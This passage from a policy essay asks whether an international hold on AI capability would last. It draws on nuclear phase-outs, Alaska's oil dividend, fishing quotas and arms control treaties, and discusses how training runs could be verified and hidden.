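By then those reactors supplied only about 6 per cent of the country's electricity. Wind, solar, coal, gas and imports had replaced the other reactors over 12 years, so each closure had made the next one easier. The power companies had accepted about €2.4 billion in compensation, planned their staff and fuel around the closing date, and did not want to start again. Friedrich Merz had opposed the closures, but he did not make a restart government policy when he became chancellor in May 2025. This is the kind of lock-in that Pierson found with pensions, and it lasted after voters stopped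 supporting the closures. The substitutes did not have to be good. Coal smoke harms people's health, but nobody can tell which patients would have stayed well if a reactor had kept running.

Belgium passed a similar law in 2003 and had a very different experience. Its governments kept extending the lives of the oldest reactors, so none closed under the law until September 2022. The country still got about half its electricity from nuclear power when energy prices jumped, and in March 2022 the government decided to keep two reactors for another ten years. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, less than three years after the first reactor closed. The law had lasted 22 years, but for nearly all of that time it had not taken away any power that Belgians used.

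Illinois's ban on new nuclear reactors is a closer match to a hold on AI. The state passed the ban in 1987 but kept its existing reactors, the source of about half its electricity. The ban was to last until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. The government still has no approved disposal site, but legislators exempted small reactors in 2023, and in January 2026 the governor signed a law that allowed large ones too, as data centres pushed up forecasts of demand and households complained about their bills. The legislature stopped insisting on the waste condition as electricity became more valuable, and the long list of conditions in MIRI's draft treaty could be abandoned in the same way.

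However, the ban in Illinois may have prevented very little in its first 35 years. Most American states allowed new reactors, but hardly any company built one, because gas was cheap and reactors were very expensive. Two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 came about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Some of that expense comes from strict safety rules, so fear of nuclear power is part of the reason reactors cost so much. When demand for electricity rose, even an unprofitable reactor could become attractive again. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner had closed five years earlier because it was losing money.

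Most of these nuclear limits began out of fear, but they lasted in large part because substitutes were cheap and nuclear power was expensive. Higher energy prices led countries that still depended on reactors, such as Belgium, to abandon their limits, but not countries that had stopped depending on them, such as Germany. Procedure can matter too. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and about three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum that August wanted to restart it, but too few people voted for the result to count.

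### Why AI is a harder case

Substitutes matter because the reward for breaking a limit is the value of the forbidden thing minus the value of the best permitted alternative. Under a hold, the main substitute for a better AI is the AI that people already have. That AI would be much better under a late hold than under an early cap, though the next step in capability might also be worth more. People had a fair idea of what they were giving up with cloning and German nuclear power, but nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth.

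None of these older technologies can speed up its own development by doing research, as AI could. If a secret AI project doubled its research speed every six months because its AIs did more and more of the work, in two years it would complete what would have taken seven and a half years at its original pace. A secret cloning laboratory would complete only two years' worth in that time. The San Francisco laboratory hid its breach for almost eight months and gained, at most, an advantage in a race for a patent. A similar head start in AI could set off the race that Davidson warned about.

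A reversal also takes effect more slowly with reactors than it would with AI. Belgium's repeal did not produce a new reactor, and building one would take ten years or more, long enough for two or three elections and perhaps another reversal. Germany reversed course again in 2011, restoring its phase-out before the extended reactor lifetimes had made much difference. If a government lifted a hold on AI, companies that already had the chips could train a more capable model within months, and voters who regretted the decision would have little time to object.

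A good safety record is also weaker evidence of future safety for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. Biologists learned something from each safe experiment with K-12 about the risk of the next. Researchers would learn much less about a more capable system from ten safe years with AI at a fixed level of capability, but voters and officials would probably relax anyway, as they did about gene splicing.

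## Oil dividends and fishing quotas

Governments that restricted cloning or nuclear power did not pay the public to accept the restrictions. Plan A would pay people a dividend from the sale of permits, which might lead them to keep supporting the deal. Some idea of whether this works comes from Alaska, which has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982, and from countries that give fishers tradable shares of a limited catch.

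### How Alaska pays its dividend

After oil companies found a huge oil field at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska sold drilling leases for $900 million, about seven times its annual budget. The state spent it all before any oil flowed. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith, 2011) describes how this convinced most Alaskans that they had to keep some oil money away from their legislature. In 1976 they voted two to one to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal.

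Governor Jay Hammond wanted some of the earnings to go directly to residents, in a deliberate attempt to produce policy feedback. *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017) quotes his hope that this would create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund.

Everyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children, gets the same dividend. Under the original formula, residents shared about half of the fund's average annual earnings over the previous five years. Up to 2016, dividends ranged from about $300 to $2,100. The 2010 payment of $1,281 added 3 per cent to the average resident's income, whereas Plan A's dividend would become most people's main income.

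The Alaska Permanent Fund's rule against spending its principal resembles a limit on AI capability, because Alaskans give up something valuable now to be safer later. The fund does not limit how much oil companies pump. A dividend could make people support the spending rule, but it could also make them support only the payment, or want more drilling to increase it, which would be like demanding more capable AI.

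### The vote of 1999 and the cuts since 2016

In 1999 the governor and most legislators wanted to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999) set an advisory vote for 14 September. Supporters promised dividends of more than $1,700 that year and the next, falling to $1,300 in 2002, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Alaska Special Election Statement in Support* (1999). About 83 per cent of voters opposed the plan, although the legislature could already have spent the earnings without asking them.

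*Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*, a Reuters report in Deseret News, describes the vote as a refusal to accept smaller dividends, though the result could also look like a vote for saving. Thrifty voters and voters who wanted their cheque both had reason to vote no, so we can't infer from it how many there were of each.

The oil price fell steeply from 2014, when Alaska was producing about a quarter as much oil as at its peak. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had no sales tax. By 2017 it had revenue of $1.2 billion for a budget of $4.3 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the 2016 dividend, the first cut in its history. The Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016) treated the veto as a test of the belief that political pressure would protect a dividend from politicians once people were receiving it.

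Marks reports that the veto led to a lawsuit, an effort to recall Walker and a fall in his approval rating. But the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the state didn't have to pay the amount in the formula, and legislators have chosen the amount each year since.

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2019 | About $3,000 | $1,600 |
| 2026 | About $3,800 | $1,200 |

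Residents got about half of the formula amount in 2017 and 2019, but less than a third in 2026. The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and the 2019 figures come from its *Even before vetoes, poll by anti-tax Gov. Dunleavy shows Alaskans narrowly favoring more taxes* (2019). For 2026, KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) gives the formula amount, which a House committee had approved, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives the payment, which includes $200 of energy relief.

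Voters reacted in 2018 by electing Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. He proposed it in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time, according to the Juneau Independent. The Juneau Empire reports that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, so recipients still have some influence. But paying the full dividend would have meant cutting services deeply, introducing new taxes or emptying the state's reserves, which voters also disliked.

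The fund now pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations in an ordinary year, a use that voters rejected in 1999. In a poll reported by The Cordova Times, only 35 per cent of Alaskans knew about this change. Receiving a dividend from a fund may not help people notice when a government changes how it uses the fund.

The fund grew from $32 billion in 2010 to $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Alaska's constitution protects the principal, while only an ordinary law sets the dividend formula. The saving rule has therefore lasted better than the dividend that was meant to protect it.

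### Did Alaskans come to support saving, the cheque or more oil?

The best evidence that the dividend encouraged saving is that legislators put extra money into the fund when they could have spent it on their own supporters. By 2010 these voluntary deposits, made on top of the required royalties, came to $7 billion, more than a fifth of the fund's total value. Goldsmith argues that legislators saved the money partly because a larger fund meant larger dividends. He thinks that without the dividend, Alaska would probably still have a fund, but a much smaller one.

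Marks is less sure that the dividend was necessary. Norway pays no dividend from its oil fund, yet by 2017 it had saved about twice as much per person as Alaska. He estimates that Alaska's fund would have had another $80 billion if the state had reinvested the $21 billion it had paid out by 2016. But that estimate assumes politicians would have left the money alone, which Hammond doubted. Alberta's fund, which didn't pay a dividend either, didn't grow for many years. Norway kept its income tax and value-added tax when the oil money arrived, so its government could afford to save more.

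A 1984 survey found that Alaskans preferred giving the fund's earnings to households over saving more of them, although they overwhelmingly wanted to protect the fund against inflation. In 2017 a polling firm interviewed 1,004 voters for the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad 2017) reports that 62 per cent thought the principal should never be touched, while 31 per cent saw it as a reserve for a crisis. This shows real support for saving, but no one knows how many would have given the same answers if they had never received a dividend.

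Support for the payment itself grew much more clearly. Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic income to lower taxes* reports that the share of Alaskans who would have ended the dividend to avoid higher taxes fell from 71 per cent in 1984 to 36 per cent in 2017. By 2017, a generation of Alaskans had received the dividend since birth.

People were most willing to defend the dividend when someone else would pay for it. In Harstad's survey, four times as many voters preferred cutting the oil industry's tax credits as preferred halving the dividend. Data for Progress' *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding* reports that in March 2025, higher oil taxes were the only one of five ways to fix the state budget that had majority support. But in AARP's 2021 survey of its Alaskan members, supporters of capping the dividend to pay for services outnumbered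 opponents by 15 percentage points. The Cordova Times reports that 53 per cent of Alaskans opposed putting the dividend in the constitution if that required new taxes.

Defenders of the dividend sometimes made saving harder. The fund's managers wanted to run it like a university endowment, which would have protected it against inflation automatically. Goldsmith writes that this had still not happened by 2011, largely because the public suspected that any change was an attack on the dividend. He adds that many people had begun to mistakenly call the fund the "Alaska Permanent Dividend Fund". People who live on Plan A's dividend might likewise resist a safety measure that threatened to reduce it.

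Nobody seems to have measured whether the dividend made Alaskans want more drilling. Hammond expected recipients to support oil projects that paid good royalties, but under the original formula they had little to gain. If new wells brought the state an extra $1 billion in royalties, a quarter of that would go into the fund. If the fund earned 5 per cent a year, half of the extra earnings would give each of Alaska's roughly 640,000 recipients about $10 a year.

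The incentive became much stronger once the dividend had to compete with public services for money. The legislature would now have the other $750 million to spend, and if it all went to dividends, each person would get an extra $1,170 that year. When oil prices rose in the spring of 2026, the House committee proposed its $3,800 dividend. One candidate for governor, quoted by the Alaska Watchman (2026), promised to pay for both dividends and services through more resource development. But Alaskans have other reasons to want drilling, since petroleum has supported about a third of the state's jobs.

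Plan A's dividend would come from each year's permit sales, so it would be more like the dividend Alaska pays now than the one Hammond designed. Governments could weaken this link by investing the fees and paying people from the returns. But a fund would take time to build, and people who lost their jobs would need the money immediately.

### Why a fisher might want a lower limit

Fisheries are a closer comparison to permits, because holders of fishing rights earn their living from the resource the government limits. A total allowable catch is the most that all boats together may take from a stock of fish in a year. An individual transferable quota gives its owner a fixed share of that catch, which the owner can usually sell or rent out.

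Suppose the total limit is 1,000 tonnes a year and a fisher owns 5 per cent of it. She may catch 50 tonnes, and if she makes $1,000 a tonne, she earns $50,000 a year. Scientists then recommend a limit of 800 tonnes for three years so that the stock can recover. She would catch 40 tonnes and lose $10,000 a year, or $30,000 over the three years. If the recovered stock could support a limit of 1,500 tonnes, she would then catch 75 tonnes and earn $25,000 a year more than before the cut. She would make up the $30,000 in the second year after the recovery.

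A fisher who owns a quota share has a reason to support a cut in the catch even if she plans to retire before the stock recovers. A buyer who expects the recovery will pay more for her share, so she can collect part of the future benefit now. A fisher who only rents a quota has no such reason.

Without individual shares, faster boats or newcomers might take any extra fish, so each crew would race to catch as much as possible before the fleet reached the limit. Fishers would also have more reason to lobby for a higher limit this year, since none of them could count on a share of next year's fish.

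In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) tested whether tradable shares protect fish. They compiled records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of these had adopted tradable shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its yearly catch had fallen below a tenth of its highest recorded catch. About 27 per cent of all fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but the rate was about half as high among those with tradable shares.

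Countries might have introduced shares mainly where the fish were already doing well. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues compared similar fisheries in the same ecosystems or with related species, and looked at how individual fisheries changed after adopting shares. In the matched comparisons, fisheries with shares were about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed. The collapse rate was rising by about half a percentage point a year in fisheries without shares, and each further year with shares roughly cancelled that rise. They calculated that if every fishery had adopted shares in 1970, only 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003.

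That last figure assumes that shares would work equally well everywhere, although only about 1 per cent of the fisheries had tried them. Those were mostly in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, whose governments can enforce a catch limit. Some of the benefit may have come from better science and inspection introduced at the same time. Essington (2010), in *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, found that catches and fishing pressure became steadier under such systems, but found less evidence of a consistent change in average fish numbers. Tradable shares probably help, but perhaps more by making an enforced limit easier for fishers to accept than by making them care more about conservation.

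### European ministers and the scientists' advice

European Union ministers meet each December to set many of the next year's catch limits. Each country has a fixed share of most of these catches, so its fleet should gain when a stock recovers, like the fisher in the example. Yet *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) found that ministers set about seven in ten limits above the scientific advice between 2001 and 2015. On average, the limits exceeded the advice by about 20 per cent.

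A fixed share was not enough because ministers can't sell it and may be out of office before the fish recover. A minister who accepts a cut faces angry crews at home within days. If he wins a higher limit, his fleet gets more fish immediately, and every country that fishes the stock shares the loss later.

The results have since improved. The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) reports that typical fishing pressure on stocks in the North-East Atlantic fell from 51 per cent above the sustainable level in 2003 to within that level by 2024. The proportion of overfished stocks fell from 67.5 to 31 per cent. The Commission credits limits on fishing, better monitoring and catch limits that follow scientific advice. For 2026, ministers set 81 per cent of the Atlantic limits at sustainable levels, according to the Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities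 for 2026*.

This record is encouraging for any limit that governments have to renew every year. European law gives ministers a target, which is the largest catch that a stock can sustain in the long run. Scientists publish estimates of how far each stock is from that target, so although ministers can still ignore the advice, everyone can see when they do.

EU governments still resist cuts when the loss to their own fleets is large. In December 2025 the Commission wanted to reduce the number of days trawlers could fish in the Mediterranean. Spain opposed the cut and kept 143 days for 2026, about the same as the year before, according to Business Recorder's *EU countries strike deal on 2026 fishing quotas, avoid tighter Mediterranean curbs*. The European Commission (2025) said it could not support the compromise. The conservation group Oceana said in World Fishing's *EU fishing limits will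 not end overfishing* that 55 per cent of the region's stocks were still overfished.

When a limit works, people also press to relax it. Agence Europe's *European ministers call for improved stock status to be taken into account* reports that in June 2025 ministers asked the Commission to consider the recovery of fish stocks when it negotiated the next quotas. That is reasonable for fish, because a larger stock can support a larger catch. A government might likewise ask to loosen a hold on AI after several quiet years, but those years would not have made a more capable model safer unless researchers had used them well.

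Governments that share a limit can together exceed it when no one can overrule them. Countries around the North-East Atlantic argued for years over their shares of the mackerel catch and set their own quotas, which together exceeded the scientific advice. Scientists recommended a 70 per cent cut for 2026. EUbusiness reports that EU ministers could set only provisional limits while talks with the other countries continued. A US–China deal on AI would have fewer members at first, but Plan A expresses the hope that many countries will join.

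Some boat owners also got around the rules by understating the power of their engines. European countries limit the total engine power of their fleets, but a study completed for the European Commission in 2019 found that most of the boats it tested had more powerful engines than their licences allowed. Similarly, anyone who sells permits for compute would have to check each chip's actual performance.

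### What owners of compute permits would defend

A company that had bought one of Plan A's permits would lose money if the government issued many more, so it would have a good reason to defend the cap on compute and robots. That reason would be strongest if permits lasted for many years and companies could sell them. If a permit expired after a year, its owner would want permits to be scarce that year but cheap the next.

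The fisher in the example accepts a smaller catch because she will get more fish later. An AI company that accepts a ceiling on capability gets no similar return, and a better model would probably raise its income almost immediately. The danger would be uncertain and would probably come later, and everyone in the world would share it. Permit holders would therefore be in much the same position as a European minister who can win his fleet a larger catch today, and we should expect them to press for a higher ceiling.

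Some permit holders, such as firms whose products a better model would make obsolete, would still prefer to keep the ceiling. The threat to destroy data centres would also deter permit holders from backing a breach, but not from backing an increase that both governments agreed to.

Governments could try to make permits work more like fishing quotas by selling long-lasting permits that would become void if anyone raised the ceiling before independent experts had approved the increase. Owners would then have a reason to watch one another and to oppose an early increase. But a government determined to raise the ceiling could promise to replace the old permits with new ones, and its AI companies would probably accept.

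The improvement in European fishing suggests that a published measure of danger might do more than ownership to keep a limit in place. Scientists can estimate how many fish are left each year, and ministers can see whether a smaller catch has helped. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of how close AI is to escaping human control, and AI companies still disagree about how to measure capability.

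## Arms limits and military usefulness

A government that limits its weapons while a rival cheats could lose a war, so states are usually much more cautious about arms agreements than about fishing quotas, where a limit set too low means a smaller catch. AI is already useful to armed forces, and a deal between the United States and China would restrain both military and civilian AI. The history of arms control gives some idea of whether governments would keep such a deal.

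### When governments accept limits on weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) look at attempts to limit weapons from the medieval crossbow to the cluster bomb. They argue that governments want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, harms civilians or could set off an arms race, but its military value counts for more. Most armies have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nothing else does the same job.

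Governments also need a clear limit, a practical way to follow it and a way to check on each other, and it helps if only a few countries have to agree. A complete ban tends to last longer than a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances. Between the world wars, the naval powers repeatedly agreed that submarines must warn merchant ships before attacking and make sure the crews were safe. To obey, a captain had to surface, which made the submarine easy to ram or shoot and gave up its main advantage. Germany ordered its crews to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, and began to abandon them within weeks. The American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

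This account doesn't clearly favour limiting a technology early or late. Scharre and Lamberth think a new weapon is easier to ban in some respects, because armed forces don't yet depend on it and nobody inside the defence ministry is lobbying for it. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before they were in common use, though armies could still use lasers that dazzle. But a government may refuse to give up a weapon before it knows what the weapon is worth, and people may not understand how horrible a weapon is until someone uses it, as happened with gas and nuclear weapons. A late hold on AI might therefore win more support than an early cap if AI had caused a serious but limited disaster in the meantime.

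*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the problem that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that inspection becomes spying. The difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it.

Battleships are everywhere in a navy but look nothing like cargo ships, so rivals can count them from a distance. Nuclear technology is harder to monitor, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy, so a foreign inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or car industry. Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and it is used almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", because any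 inspection good enough to catch cheating would also reveal too many other secrets.

They tested the idea on 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Five fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, and that agreement has no inspections. They rated 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for the theory. That is a good record, but it rests on their own ratings, and governments seem never to have tried to limit motor vehicles, so that case is weak evidence.

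### How usefulness makes inspection harder

A technology can move into the dead zone as it becomes more useful. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence agencies could usually tell what the Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and relied on each side's own intelligence to detect them. During the 1970s armed forces and businesses found many more uses for satellites. Peaceful spacecraft also became harder to tell from weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that inspections might expose too much about other American systems.

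The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, is still in force. So an early limit can survive after a technology becomes useful, even when governments would struggle to negotiate a new one. However, a bomb in orbit offered little that a missile on the ground did not, so the treaty has never required either superpower to give up much.

The same reasoning suggests that a late hold on AI would be harder to police than an early cap. By the time AI matched top experts, banks, hospitals, arms manufacturers and military headquarters would all depend on it, and an inspector in a data centre might learn something about each of them. An early cap would also be hard to police, since in 2023 Vaynman and Volpe already expected AI to fall in the dead zone.

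A hold would make inspection easier in one respect, because inspectors would only have to decide whether anyone was training a more capable AI, not whether an AI was military or civilian. Training used to look quite different from serving customers. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does. A company could therefore disguise such training as customer traffic, and it would have far more of that traffic to hide it in under a late hold.

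The number of chips matters too. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips when an agreement begins, and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. Up to 200,000 could be missing. If the stock then grew a hundredfold, as Plan A forecasts within a few years, the same accuracy would leave up to 20 million unaccounted for, as many as existed at the start.

Plan A's open, purpose-built data centres would help with this. If companies publish their training methods, inspectors have fewer secrets to steal. Governments can also design new buildings so that forbidden training is easier to see. Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart in a similar way. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, largely because the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and would not let the Americans inspect them. By the early 1970s the missiles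 were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

The Soviet Union moved its missiles for its own military reasons, whereas under Plan A governments would deliberately make AI easier to inspect. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose doing this for military AI through an "AI cartel". The leading countries and companies would agree to run military AI on distinct hardware or under distinct safety rules, so that outsiders could recognise it.

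Openness about research would not protect the secrets of people who use AI. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that Plan A limits how much computing power companies could run with a full promise to keep no record of what customers ask. The limit is equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, compared with 100 billion for computing with no such promise. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work reasonably well with much more private computing. More private computing might satisfy customers, but armed forces would not want war plans on any machine that a rival's inspectors could reach. They would ask for sealed data centres of their own, where it would be easy to hide a secret project.

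### What happened to four arms agreements

| Agreement | How long it lasted | What broke or ended it | What was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar naval treaties | 14 years, 1922 to 1936 | Japan refused to renew them | Wider conflict |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975, and still in force | The Soviet Union secretly broke it until about 1992 | The weapons' value to Soviet leaders, and the lack of inspections |
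| START nuclear treaties | 31 years, 1994 to 2026, with a 14-month gap | Russia stopped inspections, and the last treaty expired | Wider conflict |
| Iran nuclear agreement | Two years and four months, 2016 to 2018 | The United States left | Wider conflict |

The naval treaties limited ships that every great power valued. To avoid a ruinously expensive arms race, Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France fixed the total size of their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The treaties had no inspectors, since battleships are hard to hide. The navies instead competed in smaller ships, which the first treaty left out. The United States and Japan also turned some of the big hulls they could no longer finish as planned into aircraft carriers, which proved more valuable than battleships. A cap on one kind of AI could similarly shift money to another kind that turns out to matter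 more.

Battleships were no more useful in 1936, when Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, than in 1922, when it signed, and aircraft were making them less useful. Japan left because it resented being limited to three ships for every five American ones, and because it wanted freedom to act in Asia after seizing Manchuria. Its plans for its navy mattered more than the value of the ships.

Biological weapons are the clearest case of countries giving up a weapon they thought they didn't need. President Nixon renounced them in 1969. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable on the battlefield. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer countries. The convention that followed banned biological weapons everywhere but did not provide for inspections.

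Soviet leaders judged the weapons differently. Soon after signing the convention, they expanded their programme behind Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that also did real pharmaceutical work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof, and they did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Both theories predicted trouble for the convention, because the two sides valued the weapons differently and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

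The START treaties limited the most powerful weapons ever made. The first allowed each side 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, and the last, New START, allowed 1,550. These limits are consistent with the idea that governments don't limit what they value most, because each country could still destroy the other with 1,550 warheads, so an additional one was worth very little. But a government that already has excellent AI might still gain a decisive advantage from better AI, which would make a limit on AI harder to keep than a limit on warheads.

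Russia suspended New START in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its bases. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the treaty's expiry in February 2026 left the two countries' long-range nuclear forces without agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits, probably to save money for the war, but the American government had not answered by May. Several Republicans had earlier argued that the United States should let the treaty expire unless China also accepted limits. China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025.

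Two arms treaties ended partly because of countries that hadn't signed them. In 2002, the United States left the 30-year-old Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, because it wanted to defend against North Korean and Iranian missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and Russia ended in 2019 after Russian violations, but both countries had also complained that it didn't bind China. A US–China deal on AI could lose support in the same way if a company in a third country caught up.

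The Iran agreement had the toughest inspections of the four. Iran got rid of nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted constant monitoring in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew the United States in May 2018. He objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

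The United States left the Iran deal, even though the deal restricted Iran's technology. Iran received most of the economic benefits, and few Americans would notice if they ended. Leaving cost Boeing aircraft sales worth about $20 billion at list prices, but that was not enough to save the deal. Plan A should do better, since people in both countries would have a lot to lose. But the Iran deal also shows how a known end date can become an argument for leaving early, and everyone would know that Plan A's ceiling was temporary.

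Three of these agreements ended more because of wider conflict than because of the weapons' military value, but usefulness still mattered. Governments had mostly signed limits they could keep without giving up much militarily. When they accepted a rule that took away a weapon's main advantage, as with submarines, the rule collapsed almost as soon as the fighting started.

### Where governments stand on limiting AI

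The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made the most ambitious recent proposal. In September 2026 he said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to act as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

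None of these terms limits AI capability, so the compact would be neither an early cap nor a late hold. Its central principle could still become a reason for a limit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If the warning is right, a government that took the principle literally would have to stop increasing AI capability at some point.

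The rule "humans must stay in control" is as short and memorable as "no gas", but it is much harder to tell when someone has broken it. A soldier who approves a target chosen by an AI every few seconds is nominally in control. The rule could also fail in war as the submarine rules did, because an army that waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't.

A rule of this kind governs how people use AI rather than the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe recommend such rules for technologies in the dead zone because the rules require less inspection. They concede that other countries can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a drone crosses a border, but people who have lost control of a very capable AI might not get the chance to respond.

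The American and Chinese governments have described their aims very differently. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That July the Trump administration published a national plan called *Winning the Race*. The administration has intervened more since then. In 2026, for example, it imposed export controls on an Anthropic model, but these restricted who could use the model, not how capable the next one could be.

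China published a global action plan in the same month as the American one, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. In the plan, China calls for international cooperation on both developing and regulating AI, but does not offer to stop Chinese companies from improving their models. The plan sounds friendlier to a limit than the American one, though a country that is behind has obvious reasons to favour sharing technology.

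### Can a treaty count AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms treaties work by counting weapons and capping the number, whereas AI is a general industrial capability. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference. They say the competition depends on chips, chip factories, electricity and skilled engineers. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny all of these to China, which they expect to cheat on any agreement. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote most of the section containing the industrial argument, and that they edited it.

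Their example is a strong objection to a treaty that bans military uses of AI. It is a weaker objection to a hold, which would only stop companies from training better models and would still let people use existing ones for legal briefs. Supporters of verification therefore want to count chips rather than inspect software. Scharre and Lamberth agree that inspecting software is a weak method, since a government could change the software minutes after the inspectors left, but they list control of computing hardware as a possible alternative. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

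Dodge and Hochberg also rely on this. Their strategy would require the United States to know where advanced chips are, who rents them and whether smugglers have moved them. If it can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it has already solved part of the problem of verifying a treaty. A treaty would also need inspectors inside China, whereas denying it chips relies on controls elsewhere. Dodge and Hochberg are also right that some chips get past the present controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

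They base their distrust on history, including German rearmament after the First World War and a long list of Soviet violations. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, supports their view, but the treaty it broke had no inspections. Cheating was much harder to hide when satellites could count missile silos or inspectors could visit uranium plants, and those agreements mostly ended openly. The practical question is how close AI hardware can come to being as easy to monitor as a missile silo, and nobody has yet tested the necessary equipment between rival states.

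Denial is also risky, because it can make a rival desperate. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that strategic desperation has driven states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected a decisive loss in the race to advanced AI. He suggests combining threats with rewards for restraint, and says rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves. A late hold could allow far larger rewards of this kind than an early cap.

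### What a lagging country would gain

The critic who wrote about Plan A's privacy rules puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months. Whether an early cap would close that gap depends on how governments write the cap. If every country may train up to the level of today's best model, China catches up. MIRI's draft treaty would instead forbid new training runs as large as those behind today's best models, along with research into training equally capable models with less computing power. A country with weaker models might then be stuck with them, unless the leader shared its own.

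That would resemble Japan's position under the naval treaties. Chinese leaders might accept it at first, because being eight months behind is not very dangerous at AI's present level. But a fixed disadvantage could become harder to defend at home as China grew richer and stronger in other ways.

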